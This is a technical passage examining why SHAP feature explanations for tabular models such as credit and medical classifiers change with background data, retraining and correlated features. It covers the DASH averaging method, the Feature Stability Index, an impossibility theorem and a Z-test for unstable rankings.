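To decide when a difference was large, they compared it with differences between randomly generated explanations. For Euclidean distance, they randomly divided a total attribution of 0.4 among the features, with most of it going to about a third of them. They then calculated how far apart two such divisions typically are. For rankings, they compared two random perturbations of the same order. They tried several amounts of randomness for each measure and used the lowest resulting distance as the threshold.

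By Euclidean distance, the share of comparisons above the threshold rounded to 0% in all their main results. By top-three overlap, it was between 10% and 65% on Give Me Some Credit, depending on the model and on which of three methods chose the background rows. The figures for the FT-Transformer with randomly drawn rows show how far up the ranking the changes reached:

| Dataset | Pairs of runs with different top threes | Pairs with different leading features | Cases whose leading feature changed at least once in five runs |
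|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On the two small datasets, most of the changes were near the boundary between third and fourth place. On Give Me Some Credit, the main reason was unreliable too, because about two-thirds of borrowers would have had a different leading feature in at least one of the five runs.

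The contrast between 0% and 10–65% arises partly because the two thresholds are not equally strict. The threshold for top-three sets is below 0.5, so any change of membership exceeds it. The threshold for Euclidean distance is far more lenient, at about 0.125 on Give Me Some Credit by the researchers' formula. Explanations from 100 random rows were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from explanations that used the full training data, so an explanation could change by ten times that amount without exceeding the threshold. The raw frequencies in the table are better evidence that the reasons changed, because they do not depend on either threshold.

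The right measure depends on how people will use the explanation. Shifts of 0.01 hardly matter to an analyst who plots SHAP values for thousands of borrowers, but they can change which reasons a lender lists when it sends each borrower the top three.

### A stable background that changes the answer

One way to get the same explanation every time is to summarise the training data instead of sampling from it. K-means, a clustering algorithm, sorts the rows into groups and represents each group by its centre. Repeated runs agreed closely when Hwang and colleagues used 100 centres as the background, with each value rounded to the nearest one in the data.

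They did not agree with explanations based on the full training data. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons using k-means and 6% of those using random rows. Across all the models on that dataset, the k-means figure ranged from 78% to 90%.

An extreme version of this can happen with the two-feature tree. If the background is 100 rows, with 25 at (0,0), 27 at (1,0), 24 at (0,1) and 24 at (1,1), A gets 0.244 and B gets 0.210. If a single centre replaces those rows, it rounds to (1,0), because A is 1 in 51 rows and B is 1 in 48. Against that row, A gets 0 and B gets 0.50, as in the earlier table. This result is perfectly repeatable, but it no longer describes how the case compares with the 100 rows.

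A cluster centre may not match any real person, because it can combine a typical age with a typical income that rarely occur together. SHAP values computed against such centres are correct for that artificial population, but a lender could not honestly present them as a comparison with its actual customers.

Hwang and colleagues also tried "compress then explain", which selects 100 rows meant to match the full data's statistical properties. For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, it reduced the share of pairs with different leading features from 42.9% to 32.0%. On the two smaller datasets, the share was slightly higher than with random rows.

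### Confident predictions

An explanation can be unstable even when the prediction is confident, so lenders can't worry only about borderline cases. Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions (probabilities of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1) with uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). Explanations generally varied more for the uncertain predictions, but the top three features also changed for confident ones. On Give Me Some Credit, several models' rankings varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

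Redrawing the background rows can change the attributions but not the prediction, which doesn't use those rows. A confident prediction also may not have one feature that stands out. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in Give Me Some Credit had serious payment problems. If a model gives a borrower a 5% risk and the average prediction is close to 6.7%, SHAP divides a net difference of less than two percentage points among ten features. Several features may then get small attributions of similar size, which slight noise can reorder. Hwang and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation but did not test it directly.

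This can also happen when a prediction is far from the average, as with applicant 187. The network gave this applicant a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk, well above the 30% rate in the dataset, but no feature clearly ranked first.

### What carries over to TreeSHAP

The researchers used sampling-based explainers even for the tree models, to treat all models alike and to report attributions for the original features. Many models need a category such as occupation to be split into several yes-or-no columns, and a tree-specific explainer would have given each column its own SHAP value.

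TreeSHAP doesn't sample feature subsets, so its explanations would vary less than the German Credit results suggest. On Give Me Some Credit, however, Kernel SHAP could evaluate all 1,024 subsets, so its result for a given background should match that of interventional TreeSHAP. The decision tree's 6% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often TreeSHAP's top three features would differ between a background of 100 random rows and one of all the training data. This estimate comes from one tree on one dataset, and the rate for a large ensemble could be higher or lower.

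Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives the same explanation every time for the same trained model. But as the first section showed, that explanation can depend on the order of the tests, so it may not answer the question the reader has in mind.

A more direct solution is to use more background rows. In Hwang and colleagues' tests of the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced the share of pairs with different top threes from 49% to 19%. Even 1,600 rows, more than the SHAP documentation recommends, were evidently too few for that model. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) also found that larger backgrounds gave more consistent values and rankings, and advises using as many rows as possible, up to the whole training set. That study covered only one dataset and one neural network, but its advice is sound for trees too,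 because the sampling error of interventional values shrinks as the background grows.

Running time used to be the main objection. In the standard SHAP software, it grows with the number of cases multiplied by the number of background rows. Newer algorithms for trees process the two sets of rows separately, so the time grows with their sum, but earlier versions were impractical for deep trees. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) extended this approach to trees up to 21 levels deep. On a large dataset with trees of depth 12, the new method took less than two minutes, compared with 58 minutes for its predecessor. A lender with a tree model can now often use its entire training set as the background, so it has no random draw to repeat.

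### Choosing the comparison

Using every row removes the sampling noise, but someone still has to decide which population to draw them from. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attributions. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) had warned that the choice affects attributions "not just in quantity, but also in quality".

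Chen, Lundberg and Lee illustrate this with a neural network that predicts whether a person will die within fifteen years. They explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man twice. When they compared him with the general population, his age and sex had large attributions, since many people in that group were younger or female. When they compared him with other older men, his sex no longer mattered and his age mattered less. His physical activity mattered much more, because being active is more unusual at that age. Both explanations are correct, but the second is probably more useful to his doctor.

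A lender explaining a refusal faces the same choice of comparison group. Comparing the applicant with everyone who applied explains why her risk is above average, while comparing her with approved applicants comes closer to explaining why she was refused. The lender should choose the group before computing anything and state which one it used.

A change in how a model treats other cases can alter the explanation of a prediction, even when the background and the prediction itself stay the same. In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) simulated three groups of patients, A, B and C, with two measurements each, X₁ and X₂. In the first version, the outcome was X₁ + 0.2X₂ for every patient. In the second, it was X₁ − 0.05X₁X₂ for group C and unchanged for A and B. They explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of group A, where the rule was the same in both versions. Both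 measurements had positive SHAP values in the first version. In the second, the SHAP value of X₁ was higher and that of X₂ was negative.

These results came from neural networks and from the exact formulas, but the same thing can happen in a tree. Suppose the four rows of the two-feature tree are equally common and the output for (0,1) rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The prediction for (1,1) stays at 0.8, but A's SHAP value falls from 0.25 to 0.10 and B's rises from 0.20 to 0.25, so B becomes the leading feature. The values change because, when A is unknown, the calculation fills in A = 0 from some background rows and runs the model on (0,1), which is quite unlike the case being explained.

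Gajewski and colleagues regard this as a flaw in SHAP, which is too strong if the question is why a prediction differs from the average, because the average and the comparisons behind it have changed. Their criticism is more convincing for an applicant who wants to know which small change would get her approved. Their alternative varies the features only around their values in the case being explained, and scores each feature by how much knowing it reduces the variance of the output. However, these scores don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, and they are all zero if the variations are too small to cross a threshold, because a tree's output is constant between thresholds.

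## Boosted trees that favour different features after retraining

A lender that keeps the same background rows will still retrain its model from time to time, and the new model may rely on different features. This is most likely when several features contain much the same information, as income and debt-to-income ratio often do.

Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads blame part of this on what they call first-mover bias. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, they argue that when several correlated features could be used for an early split, the one chosen changes the residuals in a way that makes it more likely to be chosen again. Credit then builds up on a feature that training chose almost arbitrarily.

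### How a small lead grows

Suppose a model predicts how severe a tumour is from its radius and perimeter, which are on the same scale. The two features have a correlation of 0.9 and are equally useful in the population, but radius happens to fit slightly better in this training sample. To keep the arithmetic short, each boosting round fits a straight line to one feature instead of growing a tree. It picks the feature with the steeper line and adds a tenth of that line to the model.

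| Round | Slope for radius | Slope for perimeter | Feature chosen | Slope added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.950 | Radius | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.860 | Radius | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.810 | 0.779 | Radius | 0.081 |

Because the two features are correlated, adding a line for radius also removes some of what perimeter could have explained, and perimeter's slope falls by 0.9 times the amount added. Boosting selects radius in each of the first seven rounds, so if training stopped there, radius would get all the credit. Even if training continued until nothing was left to fit, radius would have a slope of 0.76 and perimeter 0.26. Radius's initial lead of 5% would have become a ratio of almost three to one, and in another sample perimeter might have had the lead.

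But winning first doesn't help radius win later rounds. Its lead over perimeter shrinks from 0.050 to 0.040 to 0.031, because each win uses up more of radius's signal than of perimeter's. The researchers' two-round example doesn't show that an early win helps either. The outcome depends only on feature A, and B is merely correlated with A. After A wins the first round, its gain in the second is 1.23 times B's, but the ratio was the same before the first round. The researchers also concede that when A and B matter equally, boosting with straight lines switches between them and no concentration builds up.

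They suggest that real trees behave differently for three reasons: trees split at thresholds, a split near the top affects which splits are useful below it, and each tree may see only a random subset of the features. This is plausible, and they have some direct evidence. When they added trees to a single XGBoost model at a correlation of 0.9, credit became steadily more concentrated. When they averaged over independently trained models, the concentration stayed flat regardless of the number of trees in each model.

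The companion paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), mainly proves a result about correlated features, but its experiments give some idea of the size of the effect. The researchers trained 100-tree XGBoost models and measured the ratio of the leading feature's splits to those of the others in its correlated group. With single-split trees, the ratio rose from 1.28 at a correlation of 0.3 to 1.99 at 0.9. With trees ten levels deep, it rose only from 2.23 to 2.49, so most of the imbalance in the deep trees had little to do with correlation.

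### Stability on simulated data

The main experiment used simulated data with 5,000 rows and 50 features in ten groups of five. Features were correlated only with others in their group. The outcome was a weighted sum of the group averages plus noise, so the five features in a group mattered equally.

The researchers repeated the whole procedure at least 20 times, drawing new data each time, and ranked the features by mean |SHAP|. Their stability score is the Spearman correlation between two runs' rankings, averaged over all pairs of runs.

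| What the SHAP values explain | Stability, correlation 0 | Stability, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| DASH, an average over varied models | 0.972 | 0.977 |
| Average over 30 models with different seeds | 0.975 | 0.977 |
| Single model, the best of 30 settings | 0.973 | 0.958 |
| Single model with about 15,000 trees | 0.953 | 0.938 |

DASH is the researchers' own averaging method. The very large model had about as many trees as all of DASH's models combined, but it grew them in one sequence. The researchers treat the large model's low score as strong evidence that the sequence causes the instability.

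That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the large model was already 0.019 behind DASH when no features were correlated, about half its gap at a correlation of 0.9. It also predicted worse than the single tuned model (a typical error of 0.738, compared with 0.614), so overfitting could explain part of its instability. The comparison between the single tuned model and the two averages is more convincing, because all three were about equally stable without correlation and differed more as correlation increased.

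The gap between 0.958 and 0.977 is small, and the score depends very little on the order of features within a group. If every run ranked the ten groups correctly but shuffled the five members of each at random, the expected score would still be 0.990. All the scores in the table are lower than that, so features from different groups must also have changed places. This can happen when one member of a group gets most of the credit, leaving the other four ranked below the members of a weaker group.

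A score of 0.977 doesn't mean that the same member ranked first in its group every time. The members of a group mattered equally, so a good method didn't have to keep them in a fixed order.

### A much larger gain on breast cancer data

The gains varied much more on real datasets. The researchers kept the data fixed for these, so any change in the rankings came from training and the choice of settings.

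| Dataset | Features | Single tuned model | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing (house values) | 8 | 0.969 | 0.978 |
| Superconductor (critical temperature) | 81 | 0.840 | 0.964 |
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin (diagnosis) | 30 | 0.376 | 0.925 |

The breast cancer features describe cells in images of tissue samples, and 21 pairs of features have correlations above 0.9. Radius, perimeter and area are nearly interchangeable, so a slight change in training can move a feature far up or down the ranking. In the simulation, most of the ranking stayed the same because the differences between the groups were large.

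The score of 0.376 reflects new seeds and settings that may have changed between runs, because each repetition chose the best of 30 random combinations of settings such as tree depth and learning rate. Choosing from 200 combinations gave an even lower score, 0.339. A hospital that kept its settings and changed only the seed might see steadier rankings than these figures suggest.

Most users will probably see much less improvement than this. The researchers estimate a typical gain of 0.01 to 0.05 for moderately correlated data, and the gain on California Housing was not statistically significant. In a simulation with curved effects and interactions, all methods were less stable, because independently trained models could learn different interactions. Averaging still helped when correlations were high.

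### DASH and plain retraining

DASH stands for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP, and it has five stages:

1. Train 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings. Each tree sees only 10–50% of the features, which forces the models to use different members of a correlated group.
2. Keep the models whose validation scores are close to the best. In the simulation with a correlation of 0.9, about 46 of the 200 passed.
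3. Select up to 30 models that use the features differently. The procedure starts with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adds the one least similar to those already chosen. It stops when the remaining models are too similar, usually after about 12.
4. Compute interventional TreeSHAP values for each selected model on held-out rows, and average them separately for each row and feature.
5. Measure how much the models disagree about each feature.

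The fourth stage keeps the signs of the SHAP values, so a positive value from one model can cancel a negative value from another. In the companion paper, Caraker and colleagues instead define DASH as the average across models of each model's mean |SHAP|. That version can't be used to explain a single prediction.

Seed averaging is much simpler than DASH. The researchers chose one good combination of settings, trained 30 models that differed only in their seeds, and averaged the SHAP values. On the simulated data, this was as stable as DASH, at 0.977. Picking models at random from those that passed DASH's second stage gave 0.976, so the third stage's selection added almost nothing to stability.

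Random forests also test whether independence between trees makes feature rankings stable, because their trees are already independent. An ordinary forest did produce stable rankings without DASH, with a stability score of 0.978. But it predicted much worse than the boosted models and scored only 0.375 for agreement on the top five features, compared with 0.863 for DASH. A model can therefore have a high stability score and still give a poor list of leading features.

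The researchers list three advantages of DASH over seed averaging. It spread credit slightly more evenly within groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. It took 140 seconds per run instead of 234, mainly because it computed SHAP values for about 12 models rather than 30, but seed averaging could also use fewer models. It also comes with diagnostics, but these need only the SHAP values from several models, so anyone who retrains under new seeds can calculate them too. Seed averaging is the better choice for someone who wants only a steadier ranking, and the researchers recommend it for that purpose.

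### The Feature Stability Index

The main diagnostic is the Feature Stability Index (FSI), which compares the disagreement between models with the size of a feature's credit. For feature j,

FSIⱼ = σ̄ⱼ / Īⱼ

σ̄ⱼ is the standard deviation of the feature's SHAP values across the models for each case, averaged over all cases. Īⱼ is the feature's global importance, calculated from the averaged SHAP values. The software adds a tiny constant to Īⱼ to avoid dividing by zero. Despite the name, a higher index means less stability.

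Take two patients and two models. The models disagree about radius but nearly agree about smoothness:

| Feature | Patient 1, model 1 | Patient 1, model 2 | Patient 2, model 1 | Patient 2, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | +0.30 | +0.10 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Smoothness | +0.21 | +0.19 | −0.16 | −0.14 |

Radius and smoothness both have average SHAP values of +0.20 for patient 1 and −0.15 for patient 2, so both have a global importance of 0.175. The standard deviation for radius is 0.10 for each patient, which gives an FSI of 0.10/0.175, or 0.57. The standard deviation for smoothness is 0.01, which gives an FSI of 0.06. A bar chart of global importance would show equal bars for the two features.

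The index measures how much the models' explanations of each prediction disagree, then averages this over the dataset. It can therefore detect instability that a global ranking would miss, but one patient with a very unstable explanation would barely affect it. The researchers also plot each feature's average SHAP value for an individual, with its standard deviation across the models, which is more relevant when explaining a single prediction.

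They also plot the FSI against global importance and divide the features into four groups at the two medians. They call high-importance features with low FSI "robust drivers", and treat those with high FSI as probable members of correlated groups. On the breast cancer data, the robust drivers included "worst area" and "worst perimeter", with an FSI of about 0.9 to 1.0. At that level, a feature's credit typically differs between models by about as much as its average size. These features counted as robust only because their FSI was below the median, and about half the features always fall below the median, even if none of them is stable. The FSI value is therefore a better guide than the label.

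The FSI measures how much individual models differ, not how uncertain their average is. With 12 independent models and an FSI of 1, the standard error of the average would be roughly 0.29 times the feature's importance. DASH also deliberately selects models that differ, so its FSI values are probably higher than those from the same number of models retrained with new seeds.

### When equal credit is wrong

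The researchers also scored each method for accuracy, or how closely its ranking matched the true importance of the features in the simulation. At a correlation of 0.9, DASH scored 0.988 and the single tuned model 0.978. But the researchers had defined the true importance as equal within each group, and DASH's restriction on features pushes the models towards equal credit, so they say the accuracy result is not independent evidence for DASH. They add that the stability score doesn't depend on this definition.

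In a second simulation, the outcome depended on only one feature. A second feature was a correlated proxy with no effect of its own, so equal credit would be wrong. The table shows the proxy's share of the credit at a correlation of 0.9. Ideally, that share would be zero.

| Method | Share of credit given to the proxy |
|---|---|
| Single tuned model | 6.8% |
| Seed averaging | 7.4% |
| Single very large model | 8.4% |
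| DASH | 8.9% |

Every method still ranked the real cause first, so DASH did not equalise the two features. However, it gave the proxy more credit than the single model did, and this credit rose to 17.3% at a correlation of 0.95. The restriction on features is a likely reason. With only two features, each tree was probably given just one, and a tree given only the proxy had to use it.

If a biologist is comparing two correlated genes and only one matters, averaging explanations across retrained models can therefore make the ranking more stable but shift some of that gene's credit to the other.

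### The model that made the decision

Another objection is that an explanation averaged over many models doesn't explain the one in use. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a default risk of 0.70, compared with an average of 0.30, and SHAP attributes the whole difference of 0.40 to her income. After retraining, the model makes the same prediction, but SHAP attributes 0.10 to income and 0.30 to her debt ratio. The averaged explanation attributes 0.25 to income and 0.15 to debt ratio. If the model the lender uses ignores debt ratio, paying off a loan would not lower her predicted risk, although someone reading the averaged explanation might expect it to.

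Caraker and colleagues reply that DASH changes only the explanation and leaves the deployed model unchanged. This doesn't answer the objection, since the applicant's decision came from that model. Their better reply is to recommend, for tasks such as debugging, reporting the single model's SHAP values alongside the average, with a warning that the single model's values are unstable. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* similarly presents DASH as an audit to run before deployment, and advises banks to record both rankings. The lender can then see from the average that the reason for the refusal depended on chance during training.

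The companion paper distinguishes between explaining one model and explaining what a class of models learns. An average over retrained models describes what a training procedure tends to produce rather than how the world works, so it includes any mistake that most of the models share.

### One ensemble or many models

The researchers cite a different recommendation from Paillard, Chen and Bhatt (2025), to compute SHAP values once for a whole ensemble instead of averaging the values of its parts. The researchers reply that this advice concerns a single fitted ensemble and doesn't address retraining. They also tested a single boosted model with 2,000 trees, and its stability was 0.956, no better than the ordinary tuned model's 0.958.

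That test doesn't settle the dispute, because a boosted model is one sequence of dependent trees. The dispute largely disappears for ensembles that average separately trained models. Chen and colleagues note in their work on series of models that Shapley values are linear, so the SHAP values of an averaged model equal the average of the separate models' SHAP values. In the loan example, a model that averaged the two models' predictions would have SHAP values of 0.25 for income and 0.15 for debt ratio.

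The average of the models' SHAP values equals the SHAP values of the averaged ensemble only if every model uses the same background rows and the same units. Averaging SHAP values in log-odds explains an ensemble that averages log-odds, not one that averages probabilities. The equality also fails if the analyst takes absolute values before averaging over models, as the companion paper does.

For some other importance measures, it matters whether we average the models' scores or their predictions. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, studied measures based on prediction error. One of them, LOCO (leave one covariate out), retrains a model without a feature and records how much the error rises. Because error is not linear in the model, averaging two models' scores keeps errors that averaging their predictions would have removed. For example, if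 one model predicts 1 too high and another 1 too low, each has a squared error of 1, but their average prediction has an error of 0.

In their simulations, explaining the averaged model gave more accurate LOCO scores than averaging the scores of separate models. They then predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 people, using ten boosted models trained on different resamples. The averaged model explained 62% of the variation, while the individual models explained 54% on average. Two proteins with known links to insulin and body fat also had clearer importance in the averaged model. When the separate models' scores for these proteins were averaged instead, the results were hard to distinguish from zero.

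These results don't cover SHAP values for single predictions, but they support combining separately trained models. They also suggest that a lender could get around the objection about the deployed model by making decisions with the average of its retrained models. The averaged SHAP values would then explain the actual decision exactly, and another round of retraining would probably change them less. But the lender would have to run perhaps a dozen or more models for every applicant and validate them as one system.

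## A proof about correlated features and a test for unstable rankings

Averaging over retrained models can make a ranking steadier, but it can't establish an order between features that are equally useful. If a tumour's radius and perimeter are equally useful for predicting its severity, about half of the retrained models will rank radius first and the rest will rank perimeter first. In 2026, Caraker and colleagues built on this observation in their Attribution Impossibility theorem, proving that no ranking of such features can have all three of the properties they list. They also proposed a test to find pairs of features whose order is likely to change.

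### Three properties that conflict

The theorem concerns rankings by global importance and uses three definitions:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the larger attribution in that model.
- A ranking is stable if it stays the same whichever model we look at.
- A ranking is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The theorem also assumes what the researchers call the Rashomon property, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The property holds if, for any two features j and k in a correlated group, j has the larger attribution in one model and k has the larger attribution in another. The researchers have equally good models in mind. If radius and perimeter are interchangeable, swapping their roles in a model produces an equally accurate model with the two attributions reversed.

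The proof starts by assuming that a ranking has all three properties. Because the ranking is complete, it puts either radius or perimeter first. Suppose it is radius. Because the ranking is stable, it puts radius first for every model. But some model gives perimeter more credit, and a ranking faithful to that model must put perimeter first, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if the ranking starts with perimeter. The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a programming language that verifies each step.

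### How much the definitions carry

Most of the conclusion follows directly from the definitions. A stable ranking never changes, a faithful one must match every model, and the proof assumes that the models disagree. The researchers looked for a common generalisation of this result and Arrow's theorem on voting, and they called what the two results share "a one-line observation, not a theorem".

If we take the definition of faithfulness literally, the theorem doesn't need completeness. A tie between radius and perimeter is unfaithful to any model that gives them unequal credit, so a stable ranking cannot be faithful to every model, even if ties are allowed. The researchers say a ranking can have any two of the three properties, but that requires a weaker kind of faithfulness, in which the ranking may leave a pair unordered but must never contradict a model. A tie then counts as faithful and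 stable, but not complete.

The assumption also doesn't specify how often the order changes, so the flip rate has to come from experiments. It requires only one model of each kind, so the theorem applies whether a pair of features swaps in half of all retrained models or in one of a million.

The ranking of two features is unstable only when they are both correlated and similarly important. In 50 XGBoost models of the breast cancer data, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" had a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48%, close to the maximum of 50%. "Mean area" and "mean concave points" had a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2%, because one was clearly more important. In data from the lender Lending Club, no correlated pairs were unstable. Borrowers' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much.

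The theorem doesn't rule out a faithful and complete ranking of features for one fixed model, such as the one that refused a loan applicant. But an earlier paper on single models, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), proved that for moderately rich classes of models, methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

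### Bounds for boosting and random forests

Caraker and colleagues also estimate how unequal the credit can become, but these results need assumptions about how trees split. For a boosted model with T trees and two features with correlation ρ, they assume that the feature chosen first gets T/(2 − ρ²) splits and the other gets (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²). They also assume that attributions are proportional to the number of splits. The ratio of the larger attribution to the smaller is then

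1 / (1 − ρ²)

The idea is that once the model has used one feature, only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the other feature's variance is new information. This is a mathematical version of the first-mover bias from *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*. The ratio, 1/(1 − ρ²), is 1.33 at a correlation of 0.5 and 5.26 at 0.9, and it grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

Real trees don't follow this formula closely, partly because a single split captures only part of a feature's information. If the feature is normally distributed, a split captures at most 2/π (about 64%) of its variance. The researchers therefore replace ρ² with αρ², where α is the fraction captured. Fitting this to models made of single-split trees gave α = 0.60.

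| Correlation | Original formula | Formula with α = 0.60 | Measured, one-level trees | Measured, three-level trees | Measured, six-level trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.95 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |

The adjusted formula works well for single-split trees at high correlations, but for three-level trees the ratio hardly depends on correlation. The two assumed split counts also add up to T, so they describe two competing features, whereas these measurements come from groups of five. The researchers call the formulas order-of-magnitude predictions.

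Lean verified that the boosting ratio follows from the assumptions, but it can't verify that real trees satisfy them. On the breast cancer data, the attribution per split was far from constant, with a standard deviation equal to 35% of its average for single-split trees and 66% for six-level trees.

For random forests, the researchers argue that the ratio is 1 + O(1/√T), where T is the number of trees, so its distance from 1 shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Suppose each tree splits once, on either of two equally useful features. With 100 trees, a typical result is 55 splits against 45, a ratio of 1.22. With 10,000 trees, it is 5,050 against 4,950, a ratio of 1.02. The researchers did not formalise this bound in Lean or test it experimentally. The bound also assumes that the features are equally useful in the training sample, but one will usually fit slightly better by chance.

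Even if the bound holds, it makes the credit more equal without making the order stable. A forest that gives one feature 2% more credit than the other still ranks that feature first, and the next forest may rank the other first.

### Unstable rankings in 77 datasets

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets, mostly from a standard machine-learning benchmark. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each, changing only the seed, and ranked the features by mean |SHAP| on the same 500 rows. For every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in either direction, they calculated a flip rate, the share of models that ranked the pair in the opposite order from the majority. They called a dataset unstable if any of these pairs had a flip rate above 10%.

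By this standard, 52 of the 77 datasets (68%, 95% confidence interval 56% to 77%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

With 20 models, a pair's measured flip rate exceeds 10% when at least three models disagree with the majority. The chance of this is 32% if the pair's true flip rate is exactly 10%, 60% if it is 15%, and 79% if it is 20%. The researchers conclude that 68% is a conservative lower bound and that the real figure is probably 75–85%.

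That conclusion accounts only for missed pairs, but the survey can also overcount. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold by luck. If a dataset had 20 such pairs, all independent, there would be a 79% chance of at least one crossing. Datasets with many features have many pairs, which probably explains part of the 93%.

The survey also gives no extra weight to important features, so a swap between 40th and 41st place is enough for a dataset to count as unstable. It is good evidence that some of the order in a full ranking is often arbitrary, but it doesn't measure how often the top feature changes.

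The share also depends on the training settings. The researchers tried three combinations of tree depth, number of trees and learning rate on eight of the datasets, and between four and six of the eight were unstable.

### The Z-test

The researchers' test starts by training at least five models with different seeds. For each model, the analyst calculates the global importance of two features and subtracts one from the other. If D̄ is the average gap over M models and σ̂ is its standard deviation, then

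Z = |D̄| / (σ̂ / √M)

The denominator is the standard error of the average gap. The researchers treat a pair as unstable if Z is below 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Here is an example with five imaginary credit models:

| Model | Importance of income | Importance of debt ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | +0.06 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.17 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.17 | +0.03 |
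| 4 | 0.14 | 0.19 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.15 | +0.07 |

The average gap is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so Z is 0.02/(0.05/√5), or 0.89. The test flags the pair.

If 0.02 and 0.05 are the true values and the gap is normally distributed, the chance that a single model reverses the order is Φ(−0.02/0.05), or about 34%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two retrained models would disagree about 45% of the time, since they disagree whenever exactly one of them reverses the order.

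In the researchers' data, this formula was accurate for most of its range. For pairs whose gap was between 0.5 and 1 times the spread, it predicted an average flip rate of 22.7%, and the actual rate was 22.9%. For smaller gaps, like the one in the example, it predicted 40% but the actual rate was 18%, so the 34% could be too high for a real model. Caraker and colleagues have since reported a diagnostic that doesn't assume a normal distribution and performs better.

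A pair of features can pass the test even when a single model's ranking of them is unreliable. Z grows with the square root of the number of models, so with 25 models the expected Z in the example is 2.0 and the pair would pass about half the time, even though each model would still have a 34% chance of reversing the order. The researchers suggest that a Z of at least 1.96 implies a flip rate of roughly 2.5% or less, but this is true only of the average over the M models. By their formula, a pair that just passes has a single-model flip rate of about 19% with five models and about 39% with 50.

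In their breast cancer results, the test flagged 47 of the 435 pairs, and all 47 were unstable. But more than 160 pairs had flip rates above 10%, so the test missed most of the unstable pairs. Dividing the average gap by its standard deviation, without the √M factor, is a better way to judge a single model's ranking. A result of 1.28 corresponds to a 10% flip rate, and 1.64 to 5%.

The researchers also report a correlation of −0.89 between Z and the flip rate on these data. Z and the flip rate are calculated from the same 50 models, so some correlation is inevitable, and the researchers found −0.56 in random numbers. Among the 49 pairs with Z below 2, where the order is most in doubt, the correlation was −0.53. A stronger check would be to calculate Z from five models and compare it with the flip rate in a separate set of models.

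A threshold of 1.96 is also too low for five models, because it assumes that the standard deviation is known. When the standard deviation is estimated from five models, two exactly tied features will pass the test about 12% of the time instead of 5%. A threshold of 2.78 brings the rate back to 5%.

The test also requires models that differ. When the researchers turned off XGBoost's random sampling of rows and features, all 50 seeds gave identical rankings. Their sample code changes only the seed and keeps XGBoost's default settings, which use every row and feature for every tree. The models would then be identical, the standard deviation would be zero, and the test would never flag anything. An analyst should turn sampling on or train each model on different rows.

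### How many models to average

The same reasoning tells us how many models to average. If Δ is the true gap and σ is its standard deviation, the average of M models reverses the order with probability Φ(−√M × Δ/σ). Keeping this at or below 5% requires

M ≥ 2.71 σ²/Δ²

where 2.71 is the square of 1.645, the point that a normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. In the example, σ²/Δ² is 6.25, so the answer is 17 models.

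| Models averaged | Chance that the average reverses the order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 19% |
| 17 | 5% |
| 25 | 2.3% |
| 34 | 1% |

Caraker and colleagues claim that averaging 25 models brings the flip rate below 1%. In this example the rate is still about 2%, and it would be higher for a smaller gap. The claim comes from a simulation, but the accompanying plot shows the relative variation of the averaged attributions approaching 1%, not the flip rate. In another of their simulations, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%.

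For worst perimeter and worst area in the breast cancer data, the gap was only about 0.15 times the spread, so the formula gives about 120 models. With 25 models, the flip rate was still 30%. The researchers report that it fell to zero with 50, but they had trained only 50 models. Unless they drew the same model more than once, every average of 50 used the same models, so the ranking could not flip.

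They suggest estimating the gap and spread from a pilot run of five models, which is too few when the gap is small. In the example, the standard error of the gap after five models is 0.022, larger than the gap itself. The formula would give 5 models if the true gap were 0.04 and 68 if it were 0.01.

If two features are exactly tied, no number of models is enough to rank them reliably. Averaging over more models shrinks the gap between them, but the gap is still as likely to be negative as positive. The proof that averaging produces a tie assumes that each feature leads in the same number of models. Random seeds don't guarantee this, and it is impossible with two features and 25 models. The analyst therefore needs a rule for declaring a tie, such as a minimum value of Z.

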